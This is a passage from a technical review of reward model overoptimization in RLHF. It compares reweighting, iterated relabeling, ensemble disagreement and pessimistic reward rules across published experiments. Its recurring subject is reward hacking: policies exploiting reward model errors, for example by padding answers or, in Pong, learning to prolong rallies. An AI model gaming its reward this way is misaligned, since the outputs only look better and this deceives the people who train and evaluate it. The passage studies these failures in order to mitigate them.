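The language model experiments used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to label the data and judge the results. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference responses.

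| Policy and task | Standard reinforcement learning | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average over several random seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the results, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

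The importance weights probably explain little of these substantial gains. Raw weights vary too much to use, so for language models the researchers capped each weight at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is then about 1.002, and a pair that the new policy makes a billion times less likely still gets a weight of about 0.98. The retrained reward model is therefore trained on almost the same loss as the original. In a comparison without the cap, raising the exponent to 0.03, which makes the weights much less equal, lowered the win rate from 74.3% to 72.2%.

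Moving the KL penalty's reference accounts for much of the improvement. In a single-seed comparison on summaries, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Some of the remaining gain may come from retraining rather than from the weighting. A retrained reward model can make different errors, so a policy that has exploited the old model would lose part of its advantage. Retraining with equal weights would test this explanation. The two-dimensional experiment used unmodified weights, so it is better evidence for the weighting, but its problem was far easier.

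### Testing on freshly labeled outputs

The direct way to measure the effect of shift is to label some of the policy's current outputs and check the reward model against those labels. A few hundred labels are enough to detect a large drop in accuracy. With 400 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points.

If both responses in a pair come from the current policy, accuracy may fall simply because the outputs have become more alike and harder to rank. Such pairs can also miss an error that affects all the outputs equally. If every answer is now 300 words too long, comparing the answers with one another doesn't reveal that the reward model overrates them all, but comparing them with the reference policy's responses does. In the length example, the reward model predicts a 95% win rate for the new outputs in these comparisons, and the actual rate is 68%.

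Distribution shift doesn't always make a reward model overestimate quality. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions with known answers, using a judge's estimated probability of correctness as the reward. Throughout 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, measured with an answer key on all 25,600 outputs in each run. Responses became longer without receiving more reward. The result is encouraging, but the judge was not a Bradley–Terry model, and 100 steps is a short run.

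Answer keys make such monitoring easy, but most tasks that need a learned reward model have none. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for changes in the distribution of scores and for outputs with unusually high rewards but weak independent support. These signs can help a developer decide which outputs to label. The survey also advises testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

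### Relabeling in rounds

Fresh labels can also be used as training data. In iterated RLHF, people compare the latest policy's outputs, and the developer trains a new reward model on their labels and optimizes the policy again. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. Going from two rounds to four would therefore help as much as going from one to two. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that each round continues from the previous policy. Relabeling leaves the α term unchanged, so it wouldn't reduce losses from selecting outputs that score well because of ordinary noise.

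Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, in the experiment comparing ways to combine the data, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence.

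Training on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the pool grew with each round. But a reward model trained only on the latest round also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first reward model had, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

Pooling helps when the network is flexible enough to fit both groups of comparisons, which seems to have been true of even these small reward models. A misspecified model can still be wrong about both groups. In the length example, fitting a line to equal numbers of comparisons from around 0 and around 300 extra words would give a slope of about 0.25, which is too low for the short responses and would still encourage the long ones to grow.

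Restarting from the reference policy in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round, as the formula assumes, often failed to recover from early overoptimization. When Wolf and colleagues also kept the amount of training data constant, the average gold score of these policies never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety in the outputs. If a policy has stopped writing short answers, new comparisons between its outputs contain little evidence that short answers are better.

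Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. More would probably remain with human labels, because the same gold model labeled the data and judged the results in this experiment, whereas human labelers would repeat any bias they share in every round.

### Adapting to outputs without labels

Unlabeled outputs are easy to generate, and some methods try to adapt the reward model to them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes training on labeled comparisons from one domain and unlabeled text from another. A second output of the network, the critic, learns to tell the two domains apart by their internal representations. The network learns to make these representations indistinguishable while still predicting the labeled preferences. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error in the unlabeled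 domain is at most the error in the labeled domain plus a term proportional to the distance between the two distributions.

The method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% when labels were in English and the test was in Korean, Thai or Chinese. It raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3% when training text was clean and test text was noisy. The test most similar to a policy drifting toward longer answers was a transfer from short arguments to long student essays. The method raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.508 to 0.556 in that test, while training on labeled essays gave 0.855. None of the tests used the outputs of an optimized policy.

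The method may work less well on an optimized policy's outputs. Translation changes an answer's language but leaves its quality roughly the same, so the network can safely ignore the change in language. An optimized policy's outputs differ from the reference policy's in the features that the reward model scores, including any real improvement in quality. Making the two sets indistinguishable could remove that information. It could also match long answers to short ones even though people's preference for extra length has reversed.

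Another option is to let a model label the new outputs. Ackermann and colleagues tested a published method that does this by retraining the reward model on synthetic preferences between the policy's outputs. It did worse than standard reinforcement learning in three of four settings, including both summarization settings. Its summarization win rates were 57.1% with Pythia 1B and 72.8% with Qwen, compared with 62.9% and 80.5% for standard reinforcement learning.

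## How ensemble disagreement is measured and how well it predicts error

A developer who can't label every output of an optimized policy can use ensemble disagreement, which needs no labels, to guess which scores are wrong. This helps only if large disagreements go with large errors. Tests of whether they do have given conflicting results, partly because researchers built and tested their ensembles in different ways.

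### What varies between the members

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to finetune one pretrained network several times with different random seeds, which gives every member its own copy of all the weights. Separately pretrained networks vary more but cost far more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not use three full copies during reinforcement learning because they would have had to load all three at once. They also tested designs in which the members share most of the network. The table shows how many weights a developer must store for five members built on a 7-billion-parameter network.

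| Design | What differs between members | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Random seed | 35 billion |
| Full retraining on resampled data | Random seed and comparisons | 35 billion |
| Several heads on one network | Output layers | 7 billion, plus five small heads |
| Low-rank adapters | Adapters and output layers | 7 billion, plus about 30 million |
| Dropout masks | Which features the model ignores | 7 billion |

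In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained three reward models for video games and simulated robots, each on a bootstrap sample, meaning comparisons drawn with replacement. For each ensemble member, Gleave and Irving randomly gave every comparison a weight of 0 or 2, so each member learned from about half the data. The two methods should produce similar disagreement among members, because these weights have a mean and variance of 1, as does the number of times a comparison appears in a large bootstrap sample. Gleave and Irving also gave each member a new random output layer and then finetuned the whole network.

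Heads on a frozen network take much less compute, but linear heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons all make the same predictions. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) used nonlinear heads with two hidden layers of 128 units and added a penalty for moving each head's weights away from their random starting values. Where the comparisons contain no information, this penalty keeps each head near its starting point, so the heads continue to disagree.

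Where the comparisons do contain information, the heads can agree too much. One example is an ensemble of linear heads trained on the original 1,000 comparisons of quality and length, with starting weights drawn from the Bayesian head's prior. For a response that is one point better and 300 words longer, their scores have a standard deviation of about 0.86, while the Bayesian head's standard error is 1.60. The heads differ only in their starting weights, so their spread leaves out the chance variation in the labels. Resampling the comparisons for each head would add that variation.

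Low-rank adapters let each member change the shared network a little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that adapters alone didn't learn to predict rewards well, so they first finetuned the shared network on one preference dataset and then trained the adapters on another. All members therefore inherited whatever the first stage had learned. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. They stacked the members' adapter matrices and favored a large nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the stack's overall size. For five adapters of one row each, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and √5 ≈ 2.2 if they are equally long and at right angles. Favoring a high ratio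 makes the members' weights differ, but members with different weights can still give similar scores.

Dropout needs only one trained model. During training, the model sets random entries of a hidden layer to zero. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) keeps doing this when scoring, and treats the results of repeated passes as a distribution. If a linear output layer has weights θ and features φ, and dropout removes each feature with probability p, the variance of the score is

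p/(1 − p) × Σ (θᵢφᵢ)².

The number of comparisons doesn't appear in this formula. In the toy example with a = b = 0.5, a response with q = 1 and ℓ = 3 has a standard deviation of about 0.53 at p = 0.1. It would be the same with 1,000 comparisons or 100,000, as long as the fitted weights were the same. Dropout on the last layer can therefore be a poor measure of how well the data determine the reward.

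Some researchers average the members' weights instead of their scores. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member, but gives only one score per response. Two of the earlier training runs ended with weights (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7), and added 0.6 and 2.1 points for 300 words of padding. A model with their average weights, (0.55, 0.45), adds 1.35 points, but its single score doesn't show that the two models disagreed. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading the distributional signal for robustness.

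### Two measures of disagreement

The usual measure for a single response is the standard deviation of its scores. For K members with scores r₁ to r_K and average r̄, this is

u = √(Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1)).

For a comparison, each member predicts a probability p_k that people prefer the first response. The entropy of a prediction, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Disagreement is then the total entropy minus the average entropy:

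H(average of p_k) − average of H(p_k).

In the earlier example, the two models predict 73% and 27% for A against B. The average is 50%, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.84 bits, which leaves 0.16 bits of disagreement. For C and D, both models predict 50%, so the total and average entropy are both 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. The variance of p_k also separates the two cases. Christiano and colleagues used this measure, as did Gleave and Irving.

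Ensemble members can disagree widely about scores while barely disagreeing about preferences. If two members estimate the reward gap in one comparison at 4 and 8 points, they predict preferences of 98.2% and 99.97%. If they estimate the gap in another comparison at −0.5 and 0.5, they predict 38% and 62%. Their scores differ four times as much in the first comparison, but the variance of their predicted preferences is nearly 200 times as large in the second. A developer choosing comparisons to label would want the second, since people's choice in the first is almost certain whichever member is right. During policy optimization, the uncertainty in the first matters more, because every extra point of reward changes how strongly training favors a response.

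Both measures are noisy in small ensembles. A variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%. If the scores are normally distributed with a true standard deviation of 1, the estimated standard deviation will fall between 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases. When two responses are equally uncertain, one will appear at least twice as uncertain as the other about one time in five.

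### False disagreement from an arbitrary constant

Raw scores can differ between ensemble members that agree on how responses compare, because the loss ignores any constant added to a member's scores. This constant can differ from one prompt to the next, since people compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose one member gives two responses 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6. Both members put the first response one point ahead, yet the standard deviation of each response's score is 3.5.

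The constant can also make one response look more uncertain than another. Suppose one member scores two responses 0 and 0, and another scores them 1 and −1. Both responses then have a standard deviation of 0.7. If the second member adds 5 points to each, its scores become 6 and 4, and the standard deviations become 4.2 and 2.8. A penalty on disagreement would then lower the first response's score more than the second's, even though neither member's preference between them has changed.

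*RewardUQ* describes a remedy that it credits to Eisenstein and colleagues, which adds a centring penalty to the training loss:

γ × average of (r(preferred response) + r(other response))².

The penalty is smallest when the two scores sum to zero, which fixes the constant for each training prompt but doesn't have to change the predicted preference. *RewardUQ* calls this a crucial step that researchers often overlook.

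The constant that each member adds to its scores may still differ between members on a new prompt. A developer can subtract each member's average score over several responses to that prompt before computing the spread. Christiano and colleagues rescaled each member's rewards to the same mean and standard deviation. Rescaling works when people compare clips from a single game, because each member has only one constant to remove, but it doesn't remove a separate constant for each prompt. Measuring disagreement about preferences avoids the problem, because the constant cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's.

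### Gleave and Irving's tests

Gleave and Irving tested their ensembles on the Reddit summaries in two ways. The first was active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the comparisons that people label. If the reward models disagree most where they lack training data, labels for the pairs they disagree on should improve them more than labels for random pairs.

The researchers used a network with 417 million parameters and used each method to choose 4,096 comparisons from the existing dataset, one from every 16 random candidates. Besides the earlier rule of picking the pair closest to 50%, they tried two rules based on the ensemble. One picked the pair whose predicted preference varied most across members. The other, a form of Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and took the candidate to which that member gave the highest reward. Over five training seeds, neither ensemble rule gave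 significantly better accuracy than random choice on held-out Reddit summaries. The same was true with 1,024 comparisons, and when tested on summaries of news articles.

The second test compared disagreement with error directly. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They sampled labels from these predictions, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured each ensemble's error on a pair as the KL divergence between its prediction and the true preference. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across members ranged from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. They estimated that disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. Larger networks did slightly better, and resampling the comparisons made no significant difference.

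They suspect that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor because its members share a pretrained network. Finetuning works with little data because each member stays close to that network, but this also keeps the members close to one another. The T5 experiment described earlier supports part of this explanation, since reward models with separate pretraining disagreed more. But greater disagreement is useful only if it occurs on the inputs where the reward models make errors.

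A correlation as low as 0.36 may also mean that the pairs differ little in uncertainty, rather than that the ensemble estimates uncertainty poorly. Suppose an ensemble gave the exact standard error of every prediction, and half the pairs had a standard error twice as large as the other half. If the errors were normally distributed, a pair from the more uncertain half would have a larger error than one from the other half only 70% of the time, and the rank correlation would be about 0.35.

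Noise in the variance estimate probably explains some of the improvement with ensemble size. The estimate's relative error is about 100% with three members and 22% with 42. Gleave and Irving suggest that ensembles of thousands might be good enough, but if noise were the main problem, most of the benefit would have appeared with 42 members.

The failure of active learning has other possible explanations. The selection rules might be poor, but Christiano and colleagues had some success with the variance rule, so the researchers doubt that this is the whole problem. The comparisons might all be about equally informative, in which case no rule could do much better than random choice. Summarization is also a narrow task, so random choice may cover it well.

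Noisy labels could also hide a real gain. Even when trained on the full dataset, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with labelers on only 62% of test pairs (±3 percentage points), compared with 50% for random guessing. If using disagreement substantially reduced the number of labels needed, the effect on accuracy might still be too small to see.

The limited choice of pairs may matter as much as the quality of the uncertainty estimate. In the toy example, the two responses in a training pair typically differ by 10 words. Among 16 random pairs, the largest difference is about 20 words, and that pair is about four times as informative about the weight on length as an average pair. A new pair of equally good responses 300 words apart would be about 900 times as informative. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that writing new pairs could make active learning more useful than they found in their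 test.

### Where choosing by disagreement helped

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among three reward models to choose which pairs of clips people would compare. Each clip showed one or two seconds of new behavior from the current policy. The algorithm drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those with the largest variance in predicted preference across the models. According to Gleave and Irving, this reduced the number of labels needed in around three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the method a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse in some tasks.

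Showing people the policy's current behavior also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the policy sometimes learned bizarre behavior. In Pong, for example, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Comparisons of fresh clips helped prevent this, so if a method combines fresh clips with selection by disagreement, its success shouldn't all be attributed to disagreement.

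Dwaracherla and colleagues found the clearest benefit with a language model. They put ten small heads on frozen features from Google's Gemini Nano. Nano generated 100 responses to each prompt, and the algorithm chose two for comparison by a simulated judge, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. The algorithm updated the heads after each batch of 32 comparisons. To measure success, the researchers took the highest-reward response out of 100 new ones and calculated the probability that the judge would prefer it to an ordinary response from Nano.

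The most successful rule was double Thompson sampling. It picks a head at random and takes the response that head scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different response to pair with the first. This rule needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000.

They also tried choosing the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference, the rule that had failed for Gleave and Irving. It did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. A likely reason is that it keeps selecting uncertain responses even when earlier comparisons have shown that they are poor, and learning exactly how poor they are doesn't help a policy choose the best response.

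Some of the gain from double Thompson sampling may have nothing to do with uncertainty, because the method also directs comparisons toward responses that score well. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested a rule that favors high scores using one head and no uncertainty estimate. Double Thompson sampling clearly beat this rule too, which is better evidence that using disagreement helps than the comparison with random pairs. But it also used ten heads instead of one, and averaging them may have reduced some errors.

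A separate test suggests that the heads' disagreement was meaningful. When predicting one label at a time, the ten heads had about the same loss as a single head, but they did much better at predicting labels jointly. Uncertainty about the reward function makes labels correlated, and a model can predict that correlation only if it represents the uncertainty. In the toy example, suppose r = q and r = ℓ are equally plausible, and each of two pairs contains a better response and a longer one. A single model that predicts 50% for both pairs gives the labels a 50% chance of matching. An ensemble containing both reward functions gives them a 61% chance, because whichever function is right applies to both pairs.

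The table compares the three studies. The entries for Christiano and colleagues describe their test of selection by disagreement, which used synthetic labels.

| Study | Ensemble | Pairs to choose from | Labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Three networks trained from scratch | New clips from the current policy | True task reward, without noise | True task reward |
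| Gleave and Irving | Networks finetuned from one pretrained network | 16 existing pairs at a time | Human choices | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Ten heads on one frozen network | Pairs from 100 new responses | Choices of a simulated judge | How likely the judge is to prefer the chosen response to an ordinary one |

Neither shared pretraining nor label noise can by itself explain Gleave and Irving's failure. Dwaracherla and colleagues' heads shared even more of the network, and their simulated judge gave the same answer twice only about 62% of the time, which is roughly as noisy as a judge who prefers one response with probability 73%. The difference seems more likely to come from the freedom to choose among many new responses and from a measure of success that rewards finding the best one. These factors can't be separated using the three studies alone, which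 differ in too many ways. The preferences of a related Gemini model may also have been easier for heads on Nano to learn than those of people.

Disagreement can also work poorly for choosing which pairs to label because the chosen pairs may be redundant. In the toy example, the most disputed pairs might all concern padding, so an algorithm that picks many at once would get labels for nearly the same comparison repeatedly. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, choose comparisons that have high epistemic uncertainty and whose prompts are spread widely across the language model's feature space. They report that this substantially reduced the human feedback needed, and that spreading out the prompts was crucial to avoiding redundant choices. They acknowledge that the method may also select nonsensical prompts if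 these are scattered across the feature space.

### Four methods on the same data

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares uncertainty methods without using them to choose labels or train a policy. The methods include an ensemble of 20 nonlinear heads, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, a dropout method with 20 masks, and the Bayesian linear head described earlier. The dropout method uses a policy trained directly on comparisons and computes a response's reward from the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the reference policy.

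The researchers trained these models on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), one from Skywork (77,000), and one from Tulu 3 (273,000). They started either from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. Skywork had built its reward models on Qwen 3 and trained them on about 26 million comparisons. Because the adapter and dropout methods need a lot of compute, the researchers ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They tested all the models on RewardBench.

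Each method gives a response an interval around its score, and a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The main metric rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes. With T correct predictions and F incorrect ones, of which CT and CF are confident, it is

CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

Suppose a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident in 40 of these and in roughly 4 of the 20 mistakes, it scores 0.37. If it is confident in half of each group, so that its confidence is unrelated to whether it is correct, it scores 0.20. A good score can therefore come from accuracy as well as from useful uncertainty.

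The intervals for two responses can also overlap when every member agrees on which is better. If one member scores the responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 7 and 6, both prefer the first response, but the 5-point difference between the members makes both intervals wide. The centring penalty reduces this problem. However, when the researchers searched for the best settings, they chose no centring penalty for the ensemble of heads with some of the starting models. Computing the gap between the two responses' scores separately for each member would avoid the problem.

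No method was consistently best. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model had a large effect. The two methods that use fixed features improved substantially when they started from a Skywork reward model, but did worse than the adapter and dropout methods when they started from a general language model. Adapters and full finetuning can adjust the features, so they depend less on the starting model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

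This makes it harder to interpret the success of the fixed-feature methods. A Skywork model has already learned from about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains. Heads trained on its features may use them differently, but their disagreement does not measure mistakes in the features themselves.

The calibration results described earlier were similar across methods, so they don't settle which method is best either. The researchers also tested the intervals' calibration, but that test penalizes a bound only when the observed preference rate crosses it, so an interval from 0% to 100% would pass perfectly.

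### Disagreement on the outputs of an optimized policy

*RewardUQ* leaves out policy optimization so that the details of reinforcement learning don't obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This makes the comparison cleaner, but RewardBench contains a fixed set of responses, none written by a policy trained to exploit the reward models under test. A method could rank first on these responses and still fail on the padded or otherwise unusual ones that optimization produces.

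Zhai and colleagues measured disagreement while training a policy against the average score of five adapters. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50. Disagreement therefore hardly distinguished responses with high gold scores from responses from overoptimized policies, whose KL divergence was roughly 50 to 100. With the term that makes the adapters differ, disagreement rose more gradually throughout training.

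A gradual rise in ensemble disagreement may reflect only how far the policy has moved, so it doesn't show that disagreement identifies bad responses. A developer can calculate that distance from the policy's own probabilities, without an ensemble. A stronger test would compare good and bad responses at the same KL divergence and check whether the ensemble disagrees more about the bad ones.

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) used ensembles to predict how a robot's actions would move an object. The rank correlation between disagreement and physical error fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 fifteen steps ahead. When they made the floor slippery, physical error rose to 2.79 times its usual level while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level, because all the predictors ignored how the object had been moving.

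## What happens when a policy is trained to avoid disagreement

A developer can use ensemble disagreement during training by lowering the reward of responses the reward models disagree about, which researchers call pessimism. This is a more direct test of whether disagreement reveals reward model error than correlating the two on fixed responses, because the policy searches for responses that the reward models overrate. If the reward models also disagree about those responses, penalizing disagreement will raise the true reward. If disagreement is unrelated to overrating, the penalty will only make the policy give up good responses.

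### Combining five scores into one reward

Suppose five reward models score a response 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and −1.0. The simplest rule rewards the policy with their mean, 1.4. Worst-case optimization uses the minimum, −1.0. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance:

mean − λ × variance.

The variance is 1.805, so with λ = 0.5 the reward is 0.50. (Dividing the squared deviations by five instead of four would give 0.68.)

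Hahami and colleagues show that a single formula connects these rules. Imagine an opponent who can put more weight on the models with low scores, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new weights and equal ones. The lowest total the opponent can reach, counting the payment, is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the models. With β = 1, the opponent puts 83% of the weight on the model that gave −1.0. The weighted average falls to −0.50, the payment is 0.93, and the total is 0.43. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus variance/(2β), which is uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 1/(2β).

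Now suppose a second response has a true reward of 1.2, and all five models score it at 1.2. Every rule then gives it 1.2, so it ranks below the disputed response under the mean and above it under the other rules. The table shows the effect on a policy trained with a KL penalty of β = 1, if the reference policy is equally likely to write either response.

| Rule | Reward for the disputed response | Its share of outputs | Average true reward if its true reward is 2.0 | Average true reward if its true reward is −1.0 |
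|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 55% | 1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.50 | 33% | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | 0.43 | 32% | 1.45 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 10% | 1.28 | 0.98 |

Using the minimum instead of the mean loses 0.36 points if the four high scores are right and gains 0.99 if the low score is right. The minimum therefore does better on average only if the low score is right more than 27% of the time. If the five models were equally likely to be right, the low score would be right 20% of the time, and the mean would give the highest expected reward. Pessimism raises the average true reward only if disputed responses are, on the whole, worse than their mean scores suggest.

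Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lower reward. Hahami and colleagues also use a Bayesian argument to derive a formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)]. This formula raises the reward of disputed responses, and would give this one a reward of 1.79.

A developer with some trusted labels could compare the rules before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward from optimizing any score equals the covariance, across the reference policy's responses, between the true reward and exp(score/β) rescaled to average 1. The developer could sample responses from the reference policy, have them carefully judged, and see which rule gives the largest covariance. But as with importance weights, the sample can miss rare responses that strongly affect the result, especially when β is small.

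The variance penalty can also push the reward below every score in the ensemble, a flaw the exact formula avoids. If the odd score is 5.0 instead of −1.0, the mean rises to 2.6 and the variance stays the same, so the penalized reward is 1.70, below all five scores. The exact formula gives 2.21.

The problem becomes severe when β is small. At β = 0.01, the rule λ = 1/(2β) gives λ = 50, and the approximation gives the original response a reward of about −89, while the exact formula gives −0.98. Hahami and colleagues note that the approximation can fall below the lowest score, but still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate more than a mean and a variance. They add that the β in the pessimistic formula need not equal the KL penalty. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the recommended value.

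### Experiments with a gold reward model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., posted in 2023 and published in 2024) tested the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled pairs of responses to about 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. In some experiments, they first reversed a random 25% of the labels.

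Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed set the output layer's starting values and the order of the data. Disagreement among the members could therefore reveal the effects of chance in finetuning, but not errors inherited from pretraining.

For best-of-n, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules raised the final gold score above the average for single reward models, by about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. These percentages depend on the gold model's zero point, which is arbitrary. With noisy labels, the mean eventually overoptimized, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. These two pessimistic rules can't have avoided overoptimization by keeping the policy closer to its starting point, because every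 rule chose from the same number of samples.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With noisy labels, preventing overoptimization with a single reward model required a KL penalty of 0.2, which considerably lowered the gold score. The variance penalty worked with λ = 0.5, a hundredth of the 50 that the formula λ = 1/(2β) gives for a KL penalty of β = 0.01.

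Much of an ensemble's benefit may come from averaging, which doesn't use disagreement. The next table separates the two effects for the experiments with 25% label noise. It shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's result higher than the result of optimizing a single reward model.

| Optimization and size of each reward model | Mean | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
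| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, averaging the ensemble's scores provided most of the improvement over a single model. In reinforcement learning, the disagreement penalty added another 7 or 8 percentage points. The reinforcement learning result is therefore better evidence than the best-of-n result that disagreement helps to identify the errors a policy exploits.

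The disagreement measured during reinforcement learning supports this interpretation. When the policy maximized the mean reward, the variance among the reward models grew to nearly three times its initial level without label noise and about two and a half times with it. With noisy labels and a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. So a policy trained on the mean moved toward responses the reward models disagreed about, and preventing this raised the gold score.

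The variance penalty didn't make the answers accurate. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The variance-penalized policy avoided the repetition but said Seattle-Tacoma airport was 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

### Why human labels gave a less favorable result

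Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about whether ensembles can eliminate overoptimization, and they also found little advantage in pessimism. Besides the mean and the minimum, they tried the median, which would give the disputed response 2.0, and the mean minus one standard deviation, which would give it about 0.06. The rules performed similarly, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the others. The pessimistic rules did slightly better only when the smaller reward models chose best-of-n summaries.

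The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A gold model's choices, some randomly reversed | Human choices on the two preference tasks |
| Judge of the results | The same gold model | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and a separate prompted language model |
| Points on the curve of reward against KL | Successive moments in one training run | Separate runs with different KL penalties, each trained roughly to convergence |

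The source of the labels is probably the most important difference. A gold model that both labels the data and scores the results can't reveal a bias in the labels. If it scores padding highly, the proxies will learn to do the same, and the padded outputs will count as real improvements. Randomly reversed labels don't change this, because they don't favor any kind of response. The proxies' remaining errors come from sources such as limited data, small networks and chance in training, and some of these errors differ between ensemble members. Human labels can also contain biases that every member learns.

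Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when the judge was the prompted language model than when it was the larger reward model. With the language model as judge, win rates fell as the KL divergence grew. Coste and colleagues used only one judge, so they would have missed an equivalent problem in their experiments.

The third difference is how thoroughly the policy exploits the reward model. Partway through a run, a policy may not yet have found the highest-scoring outputs available at its current KL divergence, so Coste and colleagues' curves could miss some overoptimization. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty. However, when Coste and colleagues extended training with noisy labels from 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold scores remained stable.

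Their KL values are also hard to compare with those from other studies. For reinforcement learning, they estimated the divergence as half the average squared logarithm of the probability ratio. This estimate is accurate only while the two policies are similar. If every output's log ratio were 10, the true KL divergence would be 10 and the estimate would be 50.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues' adapter experiments fall between these two studies. For summaries, they replaced the human labels with a gold model's. A policy trained on the mean of their more diverse ensemble still overoptimized, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated the overoptimization. The penalty lowered the proxy score and raised the gold score, as one would expect if it had stopped the policy from exploiting overrated responses.

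Zhai and colleagues' question-answering experiment used human labels, and the penalty again came with a much higher gold score. But the baseline was a single reward model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of averaging. The gold score came from a 3-billion-parameter model that had also been trained on the human preference dataset. They warn that the penalty may be too large for good outputs that lie close to the training data.

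### Variance-aware policy optimization

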